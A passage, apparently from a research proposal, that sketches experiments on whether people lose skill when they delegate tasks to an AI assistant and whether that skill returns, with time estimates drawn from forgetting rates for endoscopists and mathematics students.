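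In a second phase, the researchers would lower the assistant's quality step by step, wait for groups to settle each time, and see whether skill returns at the same quality at which it was lost. They would then remove the assistant and keep testing people for months. In a further set of groups, the researchers should fix the share of tasks that people delegate. If these groups lose skill gradually while skill collapses in the groups that choose how much to delegate, the choice to delegate creates the threshold.

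How long all this takes depends on the skill. A simulated run of 200 steps corresponds to about six years at the forgetting rate Park and colleagues estimate for endoscopists, but fewer than 130 sessions at the rate they derive from the mathematics students (own calculation). An invented skill, such as solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, would be better still, because nobody would lose a skill they need and everyone would start from a level the researchers had set.
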